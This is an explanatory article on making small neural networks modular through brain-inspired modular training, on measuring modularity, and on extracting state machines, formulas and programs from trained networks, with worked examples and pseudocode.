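# Training small networks to be modular and extracting programs from them

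## What it means for a network to be modular, and to contain a program

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which a computer tunes until the function fits a set of examples. Such networks translate text and recognise images, but the people who train them usually cannot tell from the numbers how a network works. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to find out by studying the network's inner workings. Two small lines of work in this field aim to produce networks, or descriptions of networks, that a person could read. In the first, researchers penalise long connections during training so that the wiring separates into visible pieces. The central method is brain-inspired modular training (BIMT, 2023). In the second, researchers automatically convert a small trained network into a formula or a Python program, as in mechanistic-interpretability-based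 program synthesis (MIPS, 2024). Both methods come from Max Tegmark's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

### Weights, layers and hidden states

A network consists of layers of neurons, and each neuron holds one number. To compute its number, a neuron multiplies each number in the previous layer by a weight, adds the products and a constant of its own (the bias), and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the total. If z is the list of numbers in one layer, the next layer is σ(Wz + b), where the matrix W contains the weights, b contains the biases, and σ applies the nonlinear function to each number separately. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers. A weight of zero is the same as no connection, so the pattern of large and small weights is the network's wiring.

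Training starts from random weights. The computer measures the network's error on the examples (the loss), works out which small change to each weight would lower it, makes those changes and repeats this thousands of times. Many researchers add a penalty on the weights. An L1 penalty is the sum of the weights' absolute values and pushes many of them towards zero. Weight decay, in its simplest form, penalises the sum of their squares and keeps them small.

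A recurrent neural network (RNN) reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a list of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next. It is defined by two functions, h_t = f(h_{t−1}, x_t), which computes the new hidden state from the old one and the current input, and y_t = g(h_t), which computes the output. Since f and g stay the same at every step, the network can process sequences of any length. It is already structured like a program with a loop, where f is the loop body and h holds the variables.

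### Why training leaves the wiring in disorder

Swapping two neurons in the same hidden layer, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change what the network computes. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, credit this observation to Robert Hecht-Nielsen in 1990 and give a short proof. They replace the layer's incoming weights W and biases b with PW and Pb, where P is a matrix that shuffles the layer's neurons, and multiply the next layer's weights by the reverse shuffle. The activation function σ acts on each number separately, so shuffling before it gives the same result as shuffling after it, and the reverse shuffle then restores the original order. *Git Re-Basin* calculates that a network with three layers of 512 neurons has about 10^3498 such rearrangements.

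Reordering the neurons within a layer, along with their connections, changes neither the loss nor the usual weight penalties, which sum over the same weights in a different order. A neuron's position in its layer therefore depends on the random initialization, and a drawing of the trained network looks tangled even if reordering the neurons would sort the connections into clear groups. *Symmetry Induces Structure and Constraint of Learning* (2023) argues that this permutation symmetry tends to make neurons in a layer into copies of one another, which is a kind of structure but does not give them different functions.

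However, reshuffling can only reveal groups that already exist, and ordinary training may never have produced any. In some recurrent networks, one can also mix neurons together. *Opening the AI Black Box* (2024), which introduced MIPS, describes how, if f is linear apart from a constant, one can multiply the hidden state by any invertible matrix and compensate in the other weights.

Suppose, for example, that one hidden neuron keeps the running total of the inputs and another holds only the latest input. Only the total carries over to the next step, so the matrix of recurrent weights has a 1 in one corner and zeros elsewhere, with no connection between the two neurons. Now let one neuron store the sum of the two quantities and the other their difference, each divided by √2. All four recurrent weights become ½, so each neuron feeds both itself and the other, but with suitable input and output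 weights the network behaves the same. The squares of the recurrent weights add up to 1 in both versions, so weight decay penalizes them equally. The absolute values add up to 1 in the first version and 2 in the second, so an L1 penalty favours the first here. But an L1 penalty treats a connection across the whole layer the same as one between neighbours, whereas BIMT penalizes longer connections more.

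### The modularity score

Comparing how modular two networks are requires a number, usually the modularity score Q, which comes from the study of networks in general, such as friendships, web pages and metabolic reactions. As Newman explains in *Modularity and community structure in networks*, the test is whether there are fewer connections between groups than chance would give. Simply minimizing the connections between groups would not work, because putting everything into a single group leaves none.

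For a network with m connections, or edges, the formula in the documentation of the software library NetworkX (NetworkX's *modularity*) is

Q = Σ [ L/m − (k/2m)² ],

where the sum runs over the groups, L is the number of edges inside a group and k is the number of edge-ends attached to its members. The first term is the share of edges that fall inside the group. The second is the share one would expect there by chance: there are 2m edge-ends in all, the group owns k of them, and if the ends paired up at random, both ends of an edge would land in the group with probability (k/2m)².

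For example, a network of two triangles joined by one edge has seven edges, three in each triangle and the bridge between them. If each triangle is a group, each group has seven of the fourteen edge-ends, so the chance term is (7/14)² = 1/4, and Q = 2(3/7 − 1/4), or about 0.36. Cutting the bridge raises Q to 0.5. With the bridge in place, putting all six points in one group gives 0, and a poor grouping, with the two ends of the bridge as one group and the remaining pair in each triangle as two more, gives only 0.08. The score therefore depends on both the network and the grouping, and the modularity of a network normally means the best score that a search over groupings has found. Newman thinks it unlikely that any simple procedure finds the true optimum, so researchers use approximate searches.

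*Finding and evaluating community structure in networks*, which set out the measure, reports that networks with strong community structure typically score between 0.3 and 0.7. The maximum score depends on the number of groups. Béna and Goodman (2021) point out in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* that it is 1 − 1/g for g groups of equal size. A score of 0.36 is therefore much closer to perfect separation with two groups than with ten.

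For a neural network, one can use the size of each weight in place of a count of edges. The measure fits imperfectly because its chance term allows for edges between neurons in the same layer, while connections in a layered network run only from one layer to the next. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) reports that the Louvain method, a standard search for high-Q groupings, returns groups that span too few layers to follow a computation from input to output. A high Q is good evidence of clustering, but the clusters may not be the parts one would want to name.

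### Wiring is not function

The score measures where connections run, not whether each cluster of neurons has its own job. The best evidence that clustered wiring and separate jobs don't always go together is an experiment in which Béna and Goodman controlled the wiring directly. They built a recurrent network from two densely connected modules of 100 neurons each, and allowed only a fraction p of the possible connections between them. Each module received an image of one handwritten digit. The network had to report one of the digits if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit if one was odd and one was even. The modules could divide the work perfectly if each recognised its own digit and sent the other module a single bit indicating whether that digit was odd or even.

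In this design Q equals (1 − p)/(2(1 + p)), so the experimenters could set it anywhere between 0 and 0.5. They measured specialisation in three ways: how well a retrained narrow readout of each module could name each digit, which weights sufficed for each digit, and how strongly a module's activity depended on the other module's digit. On the readout and activity measures, specialisation began to rise only above Q = 0.49, and on the weight measure it stayed low until about 0.4. At 0.35, roughly the score of the two triangles, there was little or no specialisation. This may be because even at p = 0.01 a hundred connections run in each direction, while the task needs only one bit to cross.

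*Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2025), a later version, used modules of 25 neurons and again found only weak specialisation at scores above 0.4. Specialisation increased when the two digits varied independently and when neurons or cross-connections were scarce. These results come from one toy architecture with a boundary set by hand, and other tasks might divide more readily, but they are enough to show that visible clusters don't imply separate functions. *Unifying Dynamical Systems and Graph Theory to Mechanistically Understand Computation* (2026) gives a general reason for this. Signals travel along chains of connections, so clusters in the wiring become clusters in function only if those chains also stay within the cluster boundaries.

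Conversely, a network whose wiring is not modular can still perform a modular computation. In the mixed version of the running-total network, every neuron connects to every other and no neuron has a job of its own, yet the computation consists of two independent parts. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) argues that in trained networks, too, unspecialised neurons do not show that the computation lacks modules. Researchers usually test function by disabling a set of neurons (ablation) and checking whether one ability suffers while the others survive. *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* (2025) instead computes Q twice, from the weights and from the correlations between the neurons' activities, and compares the results.

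### Finite state machines, formulas and programs

A program describes a network more fully than even a perfect set of modules does, because it also gives the rule by which the parts act. The simplest kind of program that an RNN can contain is a finite state machine, which has finitely many states and a table that gives the next state and the output for each state and input. The standard example starts in the state "even" and computes parity, that is, whether a string of bits contains an even or an odd number of ones.

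| Current state | Bit read | Next state | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| even | 0 | even | 0 |
| even | 1 | odd | 1 |
| odd | 0 | odd | 1 |
| odd | 1 | even | 0 |

On the string 1, 0, 1, 1 the machine goes to odd, stays there, returns to even, ends in odd and outputs 1. It stores only whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd, which is all it needs to process the rest of the string.

van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, show how to read such a machine out of an RNN. Start from the initial hidden state, feed in a 0 and a 1, record the hidden states that result, and continue from each of them. If two strings lead to the same hidden state, the network will treat them identically from then on, so they count as one state of the machine. Once every transition leads to a state already on the list, the table is complete.

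They applied the procedure throughout the training of an RNN with 100 hidden neurons, using all bit strings up to length 10. At first the network memorised the strings, and the extracted machine grew into a tree with a separate branch for each one. When the training error reached zero, states began to merge until the machine was finite, and at that point the network became correct on strings far longer than any it had trained on, up to 10,000 bits, the longest tested. In all 103,460 pairs of states that merged, both states had the same correct outputs for every continuation. Some states for short strings can fail to merge, so the extracted machine may have more states than the two-state one above but behave identically. For this task, at least, the claim that a network contains a program is precise and well supported.

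Tables become unwieldy quickly. A network that adds up numbers needs a state for every possible total, while the rule "add the input to the total" fits on one line. Symbolic regression is the search for such a rule: given input and output data, find a short formula that reproduces them. Write 0 for even and 1 for odd in the parity table, and let s be the state and x the bit. The formula s + x gives the right next state in three rows and fails in the last, where it yields 2. The remainder of s + x after division by 2 is right in all four, and so is the absolute difference |s − x|. The data cannot decide between the two, which agree on bits and differ on larger numbers. A preference for short formulas narrows the field without always settling it. Inserted into a loop, the remainder formula gives a complete program:

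```python
def parity(bits):
    state = 0
    for bit in bits:
        state = (state + bit) % 2
    return state
```

Program synthesis is the automatic construction of programs. *Opening the AI Black Box* traces the field back to Alonzo Church in 1957. It is called programming by example when the user specifies the program only by pairs of inputs and outputs. Many methods search through candidate programs until one reproduces the pairs. Training a network on the same pairs and then extracting its rule can also produce such a program, but the hard part of the search then takes place in the network's weights.

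### Why researchers want the program

People can read code, test it piece by piece and sometimes verify it formally, which means proving that it meets a stated specification on every permitted input. The proof for the parity program is short. The state starts at 0, which is correct before any bit arrives, and each pass through the loop keeps it correct, so the program is correct for strings of every length. Testing a network on strings of 10,000 bits can cover only a tiny fraction of the 2^10,000 possible strings.

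Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) state this aim most forcefully in *Provably safe systems*. They want powerful AI systems to run only as code that comes with a machine-checkable proof that it meets human requirements. They expect that this code will generally not be a neural network, because the insides of language models look "far too messy to lend themselves to easy formal verification". Networks are good at learning because they can be improved in small continuous steps, whereas a search through all possible Python programs would have to cover exponentially many discrete candidates. Once training is over, they argue, this advantage no longer matters, and ordinary software could execute the same algorithm just as efficiently. The remaining task, which they set as the most ambitious goal of mechanistic interpretability, is to convert what the network has learned into verified code. Modularity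 helps with verification because large human-written programs consist of many small functions, each of which can be verified separately.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, including Tegmark and Omohundro, 2024) counts that proposal as a central example of a wider family. A system in this family has a world model, which describes mathematically how its actions affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which certifies that the system meets the specification relative to the model. Dalrymple and colleagues argue against relying on tests alone because testers can miss failures. Their example is ChatGPT, which was evaluated for months before its release but whose safeguards users circumvented within a day of it. Turning networks into code could contribute to such a guarantee, but the other components would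 still have to be built. Parity can be specified in one line, but Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that the formal definitions of harm and causation needed to specify "never cause harm" exist only as theoretical proposals.

The argument from execution also assumes that a compact program exists. One exists for parity, but nobody has written a program by hand that matches a trained network at translating between languages. Merely restating the network's millions of weights as Python would technically be code, but not a compact program. Faithfulness is the degree to which the extracted program matches what the network computes, and its importance depends on which of the two is used. If the program replaces the network, a mismatch may reduce ability, but a proof about the program still covers what runs. If the network stays in use and the program serves as its explanation, the proof applies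 to the network only to the extent that the two match.

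## Wiring costs and extracted automata before 2023

Both BIMT and MIPS have precursors. Neuroscientists suggested more than a century ago that pressure to keep wiring short might make brains modular as a side effect. Computer scientists were extracting state machines from RNNs by the early 1990s, and researchers began applying symbolic regression to trained networks around 2020.

### Evolving networks under a connection cost

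Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2012), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, tested the neuroscientists' idea by simulated evolution. Their networks received an image of eight pixels. Certain patterns in each half of the image counted as objects, and the network had to report whether both halves contained one. A network can do this by examining each half separately and then combining the two answers.

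The networks had at most 8, 4 and 2 neurons in their three hidden layers, and each weight was a whole number between −2 and 2. A population of 1,000 networks evolved without gradients for 25,000 generations, through random mutations that added or removed connections and changed weights. In one condition, selection depended only on the share of the 256 possible images that a network answered correctly. In the other, it also depended on a connection cost, the sum of the squared lengths of all connections, with each hidden neuron placed where it made that sum smallest. The cost counted in only a quarter of the comparisons between networks, so accuracy still mattered more.

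Over 50 runs of each condition, the median modularity score Q was 0.42 with the wiring cost and 0.18 without it. The left and right inputs fell into different modules in 56% of the runs with the cost and in none without it. In 39% of the runs with the cost, and in none without it, the network contained a pair of neurons that computed the correct answers to the two halves of the question. The networks with the cost were also slightly more accurate, with a median of 100% against 98%. When Clune and colleagues searched for the best network at every combination of cost and modularity, they found perfectly accurate networks at almost every combination, including those with low modularity. Selection for accuracy alone therefore would not favour modules, but the perfectly accurate networks with the lowest wiring cost were modular.

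In one of their control experiments, a cost on the number of connections, regardless of length, had much the same effect, so sparsity may explain most of the result in these tiny networks. In another, the wiring cost also raised Q, but by less, when the task was to report whether any four pixels were on, which doesn't divide into parts. Modules in a network trained under a wiring cost are therefore weak evidence that the task has parts. In a follow-up, *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (2015), Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues found that connection costs also lead to modules nested within modules.

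### Learning where the neurons go

Wołczyk, Śmieja and colleagues (2019), in *Biologically-Inspired Spatial Neural Networks*, brought a wiring cost into ordinary gradient training. They gave each neuron n a position p(n) in a plane and let training adjust the positions along with the weights. For a layer of N neurons, they added two terms to the loss:

T = (1/N) Σ |a_mn| · ‖p(m) − p(n)‖

V = (1/N²) Σ exp(−‖p(n) − p(n′)‖)

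The transport cost T covers the connections into the layer, where a_mn is the weight from neuron m to neuron n. It is an L1 penalty in which each weight counts in proportion to the length of its connection, so a weight of 0.5 across a distance of 2 adds as much to T as a weight of 1 across a distance of 1. Moving all the neurons to the same point would reduce T to zero without changing the wiring. The density cost V prevents this by penalising pairs of neurons within the layer, most heavily when they coincide. The full loss is the ordinary loss plus the average of αT + βV over the penalised layers, with α = 1 and β = 3.

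With the popular ReLU activation function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, one can halve everything that enters a neuron and double its outgoing weights without changing the output. Training could then reduce the penalty by rescaling weights instead of rearranging neurons, and preliminary experiments suggested that it did. Wołczyk and colleagues therefore used the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that doesn't allow this rescaling.

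They trained a single network to classify handwritten digits and items of clothing, with separate outputs for the two tasks. They then split the penalised layers in two by working backwards from the outputs and assigning each neuron to the task it was more strongly connected to. They tested each half with the other disabled. The table gives the average accuracy over three runs.

| How the images entered | Ordinary network, whole | Ordinary network, split | Spatial network, whole | Spatial network, split |
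|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side by side | 92% | 80% | 92% | 92% |
| Added pixel by pixel | 88% | 70% | 89% | 89% |
| One image at a time | 92% | 33% | 92% | 84% |

The spatial network lost almost no performance in the first two settings, and a plot of its neurons shows two clusters. It did worse when images arrived one at a time, perhaps because a neuron can then serve both tasks without interference. Disabling neurons gives better evidence of separate functions than a Q score does, but the split relied on knowing which outputs belonged to which task. Splitting the network by standard clustering of its weights instead failed completely, sometimes putting all the outputs in one group.

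### Modules in ordinarily trained networks

A wiring cost would be unnecessary if ordinary training already produced modules. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, looked for modules using a measure called the normalised cut, or n-cut. It is the sum, over all groups of neurons, of the total weight of the connections leaving a group divided by the total weight attached to its members. Lower values mean better clusters. For two triangles joined by a single edge, with all edges weighted equally, one of the seven edge-ends in each triangle leads out, so the n-cut is 1/7 + 1/7 = 2/7. The main experiments used twelve groups, for which a random division gives an n-cut of about 11. The fully connected networks had n-cuts of 10.2 to 10.4 before training.

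A few large weights among many small ones can lower the n-cut by accident, so they also compared each trained network with copies whose weights they had shuffled within each layer. Most trained networks had a lower n-cut than untrained ones, but results against the shuffled copies were mixed. Large image classifiers trained by other researchers had a lower n-cut than at least 99 of their 100 shuffled copies. Many fully connected networks trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, did similarly well against their 50 copies. Medium-sized image networks usually did not, unless training combined dropout with pruning, the removal of small weights. In fully connected networks, an L1 penalty lowered the n-cut before pruning but worsened the results against shuffled copies, which suggests that it changed the sizes of the weights more than their arrangement. An earlier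 version of the work, *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), describes the trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

Filan and colleagues also trained networks directly to form clusters. Certain eigenvalues of a matrix built from the weights are small when the network divides easily, so they added these eigenvalues to the loss. In a network with three hidden layers of 64 neurons, this produced better clusters and reduced accuracy only slightly. But computing eigenvalues takes a lot of computation for large networks, and they did not try the method on one.

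Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, defined modules by function. They froze a trained network and gave each weight an on/off switch, then trained the switches to keep as few weights as possible while the network still performed one chosen subtask. The weights that stayed on formed the module for that subtask.

In the clearest experiment by Csordás and colleagues, a network received four numbers a, b, c and d and had to output a + b and c + d, both modulo 100. On its own, the module for the first sum got that sum right every time and the second sum 1% of the time, which is chance. When they removed only that module, accuracy fell to 20% on the first sum but only to 94% on the second. In an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, the separation was nearly perfect, with accuracy of 2% on the first sum and 100% on the second after the removal. The networks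 had learned addition twice, in separate weights, so a faithful translation of them into code would contain two addition functions where a programmer would write one and call it twice.

Csordás and colleagues suspect that routing causes the difficulty. To reuse an adder, a network must bring both pairs of numbers to it in the same format, but the weights that move the numbers also transform them. The researchers found similar duplication when networks translated commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. Modules trained on some combinations of commands lacked weights that other combinations needed, even though the same rules governed both. If a network stores special cases this way, there may be no short program that matches it exactly.

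### From hidden states to a state table

Automaton extraction uses a network's hidden states rather than its wiring. Watrous and Kuhn (*Induction of Finite-State Automata Using Second-Order Recurrent Networks*, 1991) and Giles, Miller and colleagues (*Learning and Extracting Finite State Automata with Second-Order Recurrent Neural Networks*, 1992) trained small second-order RNNs on strings and then extracted finite state machines from the networks. In a second-order network, each weight multiplies the product of a hidden value and an input value, which makes it easier for the input to determine the next state.

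The hidden values in such networks lie between 0 and 1. In a 1996 version of the method, Omlin and Giles divided the range of each neuron into q equal intervals, which cuts the space of hidden states into boxes. Hidden states in the same box count as one state of the machine. Other researchers grouped the hidden states with k-means clustering instead.

For a small example, take the rule that a string of bits is valid unless it contains three 0s in a row. This is one of the seven Tomita grammars, a standard benchmark. Suppose that a network with two hidden neurons has learned it and starts at (0.1, 0.1), and let q = 2, so that each range splits at 0.5. Reading a 0 takes the network to (0.1, 0.9), which is in a new box. Reading a 1 leaves it in the first box. The rest of the table follows as in van Rossem and Saxe's procedure, with boxes in place of exact hidden states:

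| Box | Sample hidden state | Valid? | After a 0 | After a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.1, 0.1) | yes | B | A |
| B | (0.1, 0.9) | yes | C | A |
| C | (0.9, 0.1) | yes | D | A |
| D | (0.9, 0.9) | no | D | D |

This is the correct machine, but the method succeeded only because the boxes happened to separate the hidden states. Suppose the network instead stores one final 0 as (0.1, 0.6) and two final 0s as (0.1, 0.9). Both fall into box B. The procedure takes only one sample from each box, so it records that a 0 leads from B back to B, never reaches the invalid state, and returns a machine that accepts every string. Setting q = 3 would separate the two hidden states, but the user has to choose q in advance, and the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

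*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) avoided this choice by using L*, an algorithm Dana Angluin published in 1987. L* builds a machine from two kinds of query. A membership query checks whether a given string is valid by running the network on it. An equivalence query checks whether a proposed machine agrees with the network on all strings and, if not, returns a string on which they differ.

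On the same example, L* first tries the empty string, 0 and 1. All are valid, so it proposes a machine with one state that accepts everything. The counterexample is 000. From it L* derives a continuation that exposes the mistake: adding 00 is harmless at the start but not after a 0, so these must be two different states. The resulting two-state machine still accepts 000, and this time the counterexample yields the continuation 0, which is harmless after one 0 but not after two. The tests now separate four states, the same four as in the table above:

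| String so far | Nothing added | 0 added | 00 added |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | valid | valid | valid |
| 0 | valid | valid | invalid |
| 00 | valid | invalid | invalid |
| 000 | invalid | invalid | invalid |

The hard part is the equivalence query, since nobody can test all strings. Weiss and colleagues compare the L* machine with a second machine built from a coarse division of the hidden space. In the troublesome network, the strings 0 and 00 fall in the same region, but the L* machine puts them in different states because appending 0 to each gives different results. The network accepts 00 and rejects 000, so L* was right to separate them, and the algorithm splits the region. If the network had contradicted the L* machine, the string in question would have been a new counterexample. Every state in the result is therefore supported by an actual input, although agreement between the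 two machines doesn't prove that either matches the network.

The method extracted the correct machine for all seven Tomita grammars in under two seconds each, from networks with 100 hidden neurons per layer. It was also tested on networks with 50, 100 or 500 hidden neurons per layer, trained on random ten-state machines. Within 30 seconds, it usually found small machines that agreed with these networks on over 99% of strings. An extraction method that divides each neuron's range in two didn't finish in 1,000 seconds on the same networks and often produced more than 60,000 states.

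Extraction also exposed errors that ordinary testing had missed. One network had correctly classified simple email addresses on all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings, but the search quickly found that it wrongly accepted "25.net". L* never produced a usable machine for this network. After about three minutes it had proposed one with 134 states, whose classifications were hardly better than guessing. The method works well when a network has learned something close to a small finite state machine, and otherwise it mainly reveals that the network has not learned one.

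### Formulas from trained networks

State tables suit strings of symbols, but for numerical data, researchers used trained networks to make symbolic regression easier. The number of possible formulas grows exponentially with their length, so searching directly for a long formula is impractical unless one can break it into smaller ones.

Udrescu, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *AI Feynman 2.0*, another project from Tegmark's group, found the breaks by experimenting on a network. They first train it to reproduce the data. Unlike the data table, the network can supply a value at any point, and its slopes too. To test whether f(x, y) is a sum g(x) + h(y), one picks the corners of a rectangle and checks whether

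f(x₂, y₂) = f(x₁, y₂) + f(x₂, y₁) − f(x₁, y₁).

If this holds everywhere, the problem splits into two formulas of one variable each. Another test detects variables that enter only in combination. In f = (x² + y²)^z, the slopes in the x and y directions both change with z, but their ratio is always x/y. Whenever such a ratio doesn't depend on z, the formula has the form g(h(x, y), z), and one can look for h separately.

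The algorithm applies such tests repeatedly and searches by brute force for the pieces that remain. It keeps a candidate formula only if no other is both simpler and more accurate. Udrescu and colleagues recovered 73 of 100 physics equations after adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, typically ten to a thousand times as much as the previous version tolerated. They also solved all 12 new equations chosen for their modular structure, while the previous version solved five. The method could still fail on a long formula in a single variable, because these tests simplify a formula by separating its variables.

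This method uses the network only as a tool. The algorithm checks the final formula against the data, and the formula need not describe how the network computes. *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2020) came closer to explaining the network itself, because it fitted formulas to the network's internal parts. It used a graph network, which represents particles as points joined by edges. One small network computes a message for each pair of particles. The graph network adds up the messages arriving at each particle, and a second small network turns the total into a prediction. When the prediction is a particle's acceleration, the messages can play the role of forces.

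Messages with 100 components are too complicated for symbolic regression, so Cranmer and colleagues put an L1 penalty on them during training, which left only a few components active. For springs and two gravity-like forces, combinations of the true force components explained at least 97.7% of the variation in the main message components, compared with less than 4% without the penalty. The penalty failed for electric charges, where such combinations explained less than 1%, but restricting the messages to two or three components from the start worked for every force in the comparison.

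They then recorded the messages and used a program named eureqa to search for formulas that fit them. For springs in two dimensions, it returned (1 − 1/r)(0.60Δx + 1.36Δy), apart from rounding and a tiny constant, where r is the distance between the particles and Δx and Δy are its two components. This is the correct spring law, but the message mixes the horizontal and vertical forces, much as neurons can mix the variables of a computation. Fitting the parts separately also takes far less computation. If each of two functions requires a search through a billion candidates, a joint search must cover 10^18 pairs, while two separate searches cover two billion formulas.

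The same approach produced a new formula for how much matter surrounds a clump of dark matter in a simulated universe. Its average error was 0.088, against 0.121 for a formula that scientists had designed by hand. Cranmer and colleagues also ran a test in which they withheld the densest fifth of the clumps from training. The graph network had a lower error than the formula on the clumps it trained on (0.063 against 0.081), but a higher error on the withheld ones (0.142 against 0.089). The formula's lack of faithfulness to the network was an advantage here because the formula was meant to replace the network, but it would make the formula a poor guide to what the network does on dense clumps.

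### What was still missing in 2023

The spatial networks of 2019 had already shown that gradient training can produce visible clusters, but those clusters corresponded to two unrelated tasks with separate outputs. None of these methods used gradient training to visibly lay out the steps of a single computation, such as the parts of one formula. BIMT's penalty also weights connections by length, but the positions are fixed and the algorithm swaps neurons between them.

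For extraction, the gap is easiest to see in another experiment by Weiss and colleagues, who trained RNNs to recognise balanced parentheses. A short program can do this with one counter that goes up at each opening parenthesis and down at each closing one. The parentheses are balanced if the counter never falls below zero and ends at zero. The extracted machines handled parentheses nested up to eight deep and would have needed another state for each further level. Symbolic regression could have found a rule as short as "add 1", but Udrescu and colleagues and Cranmer and colleagues applied it to functions that keep no state between steps. To get the short program from an RNN, one would first have to find the counter in its hidden state.

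## Brain-inspired modular training: the method of 2023

Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023) introduced brain-inspired modular training (BIMT) in *Seeing is Believing*, released as a preprint in May 2023 and published in revised form in *Entropy* that December. They wanted modules to emerge during gradient training without anyone specifying them in advance. They suspect that artificial networks are less modular than brains because the neurons in a layer are interchangeable. In a brain, a neuron's position matters because a longer axon (the fibre that carries its signal) uses more energy and space and delays the signal. BIMT therefore gives artificial neurons positions and adds the length of their connections to the loss. It also periodically swaps neurons to shorten connections that gradient training has left long.

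### The connection cost

In the standard version, the network lies in a plane. Each layer forms a horizontal row a distance y* above the previous one, and its neurons occupy evenly spaced slots. All rows have the same width, however many neurons they hold. Because the slots stay fixed, BIMT doesn't need the density penalty of the 2019 spatial networks.

Let x be the horizontal position of a slot, from 0 at one end of the row to 1 at the other. A connection from a neuron at x to a neuron at x′ in the next layer has length

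d = A|x − x′| + y*,

where A sets how much horizontal distance counts. This is distance along a street grid, though straight-line distance would also work. In the preprint, x runs from 0 to A and the formula then multiplies by A again, which counts the width twice. Liu and colleagues dropped the second factor in the published version, which gives the same lengths as the formula here.

The full loss is

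loss = prediction loss + λ(Σ d|w| + y* Σ|b|),

where the first sum runs over all weights w, the second runs over all biases b, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A bias doesn't come from another neuron, so it counts as a connection of the minimum length y*.

If A = 0, every connection has length y* and the penalty becomes λy*(Σ|w| + Σ|b|), the plain L1 penalty with strength λy*. If A is positive, the penalty is larger for long connections than for short ones of equal weight, and the ratio of A to y* determines how much larger. For fitting formulas, Liu and colleagues used A = 2 and y* = 0.1, so the penalty on a connection across the full width is 21 times the penalty on a vertical one of equal weight. For modular addition they used A = 2 and y* = 0.5, so the ratio is 5.

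With the second pair of values, a connection with weight 0.8 across a horizontal distance of 0.8 has length 2 × 0.8 + 0.5 = 2.1 and adds 0.8 × 2.1 = 1.68 to the first sum. If the two neurons were aligned, the length would be 0.5 and the connection would add only 0.4.

A model with a single weight shows what this does in training. If the prediction loss is (w − 1)², the best weight without a penalty is 1. With the penalty, the loss is lowest at w = 1 − λd/2, or at zero if that number is negative. For λ = 1, an aligned connection (d = 0.5) ends up with a weight of 0.75, while the connection of length 2.1 ends up with a weight of zero. The penalty removes connections that don't improve accuracy enough to justify their length, and it weakens the ones that remain.

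### Why gradient descent gets stuck

Gradient descent can change the size of a weight but cannot move a neuron to another position. Suppose a useful hidden neuron at the right end of its row relies on an input at the left end. An unused neuron directly above that input could do the same computation with a smaller penalty for connection length, but training cannot transfer the computation there gradually.

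The unused neuron has only zero weights. Increasing one of its incoming weights doesn't affect the output, because its outgoing weights are zero. Increasing an outgoing weight doesn't affect it either, because the neuron's activity is zero. (The activation function that Liu and colleagues used for formulas, x/(1 + e^(−x)), is zero when its input is zero.) Either change alone raises the penalty without reducing the error, so training leaves the neuron unused. The network is in a local minimum, where every small change increases the loss, although a large one would reduce it.

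### Swapping neurons

A swap makes the large change in one step by exchanging two neurons in the same layer, together with their biases and all their incoming and outgoing weights. By the shuffling argument from *Git Re-Basin*, the network still computes the same function. The prediction loss and the bias penalty stay the same, but the connections now run between different slots, so Σ d|w| changes. The algorithm can also swap input and output neurons, as long as it records which slot holds which variable.

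In the example above, the neuron with the weight of 0.8 could swap places with the one aligned with the input. Suppose the second neuron has a weight of 0.05 from the same input, ignoring all other connections. The swap lowers the penalty on the first weight from 1.68 to 0.4 and raises the penalty on the second from 0.025 to 0.105. The total falls, so the swap is worthwhile. If the second weight were 0.9, its penalty would rise from 0.45 to 1.89 and the total would rise from 2.13 to 2.29, so the algorithm would leave both neurons where they are.

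A layer of 20 neurons has about 2.4 × 10^18 possible orders, too many to try. Instead, the algorithm gives each neuron an importance score, the sum of the absolute values of its incoming and outgoing weights. For each of the k neurons with the highest scores in a layer, it tries a swap with every other neuron in that layer. It then performs the swap that lowers Σ d|w| the most, if any swap lowers it. With k = 6 and 20 neurons, this takes 6 × 19 = 114 trials per layer.

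For L layers of n neurons, Liu and colleagues give the amount of computation as O(nkL). They seem to count each trial as one operation, but evaluating a trial involves all the weights of two neurons, so the actual arithmetic may grow faster with n. To limit the computation, the algorithm swaps only every S steps. Liu and colleagues used S = 200, or about a hundred rounds of swaps in a run of 20,000 steps.

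No swap can raise the loss, but the search can stop before it finds the best arrangement. Suppose two parallel chains of neurons cross between the second and third layers. Swapping the two neurons in the third layer only moves the crossing to between the third and fourth layers, where it may add more to the loss. Swapping the pairs in every layer from the third onward at once would remove the crossing, but the algorithm considers one layer at a time. Liu and colleagues list this among the method's limitations, along with the extra computation. One of the journal's reviewers also doubted that embedding and swapping neurons would scale to larger networks.

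### The schedule for λ

The strength of the penalty changes during training. For formulas and for modular addition, Liu and colleagues used three phases:

| Training steps | λ for formulas | λ for modular addition |
|---|---|---|
| First 5,000 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| Next 10,000 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Last 5,000 | 0.001 | 0.1 |

In outline, the training loop for formulas is:

```python
for step in range(20_000):
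    lam = 0.01 if 5_000 <= step < 15_000 else 0.001
    loss = prediction_loss(net) + lam * connection_cost(net)
    update_weights(net, loss)
    if step % 200 == 0:
        for layer in net.layers:
            for neuron in most_important(layer, k=6):
                partner = best_partner(neuron, layer)
                if swap_lowers_cost(neuron, partner):
                    swap(neuron, partner)
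```

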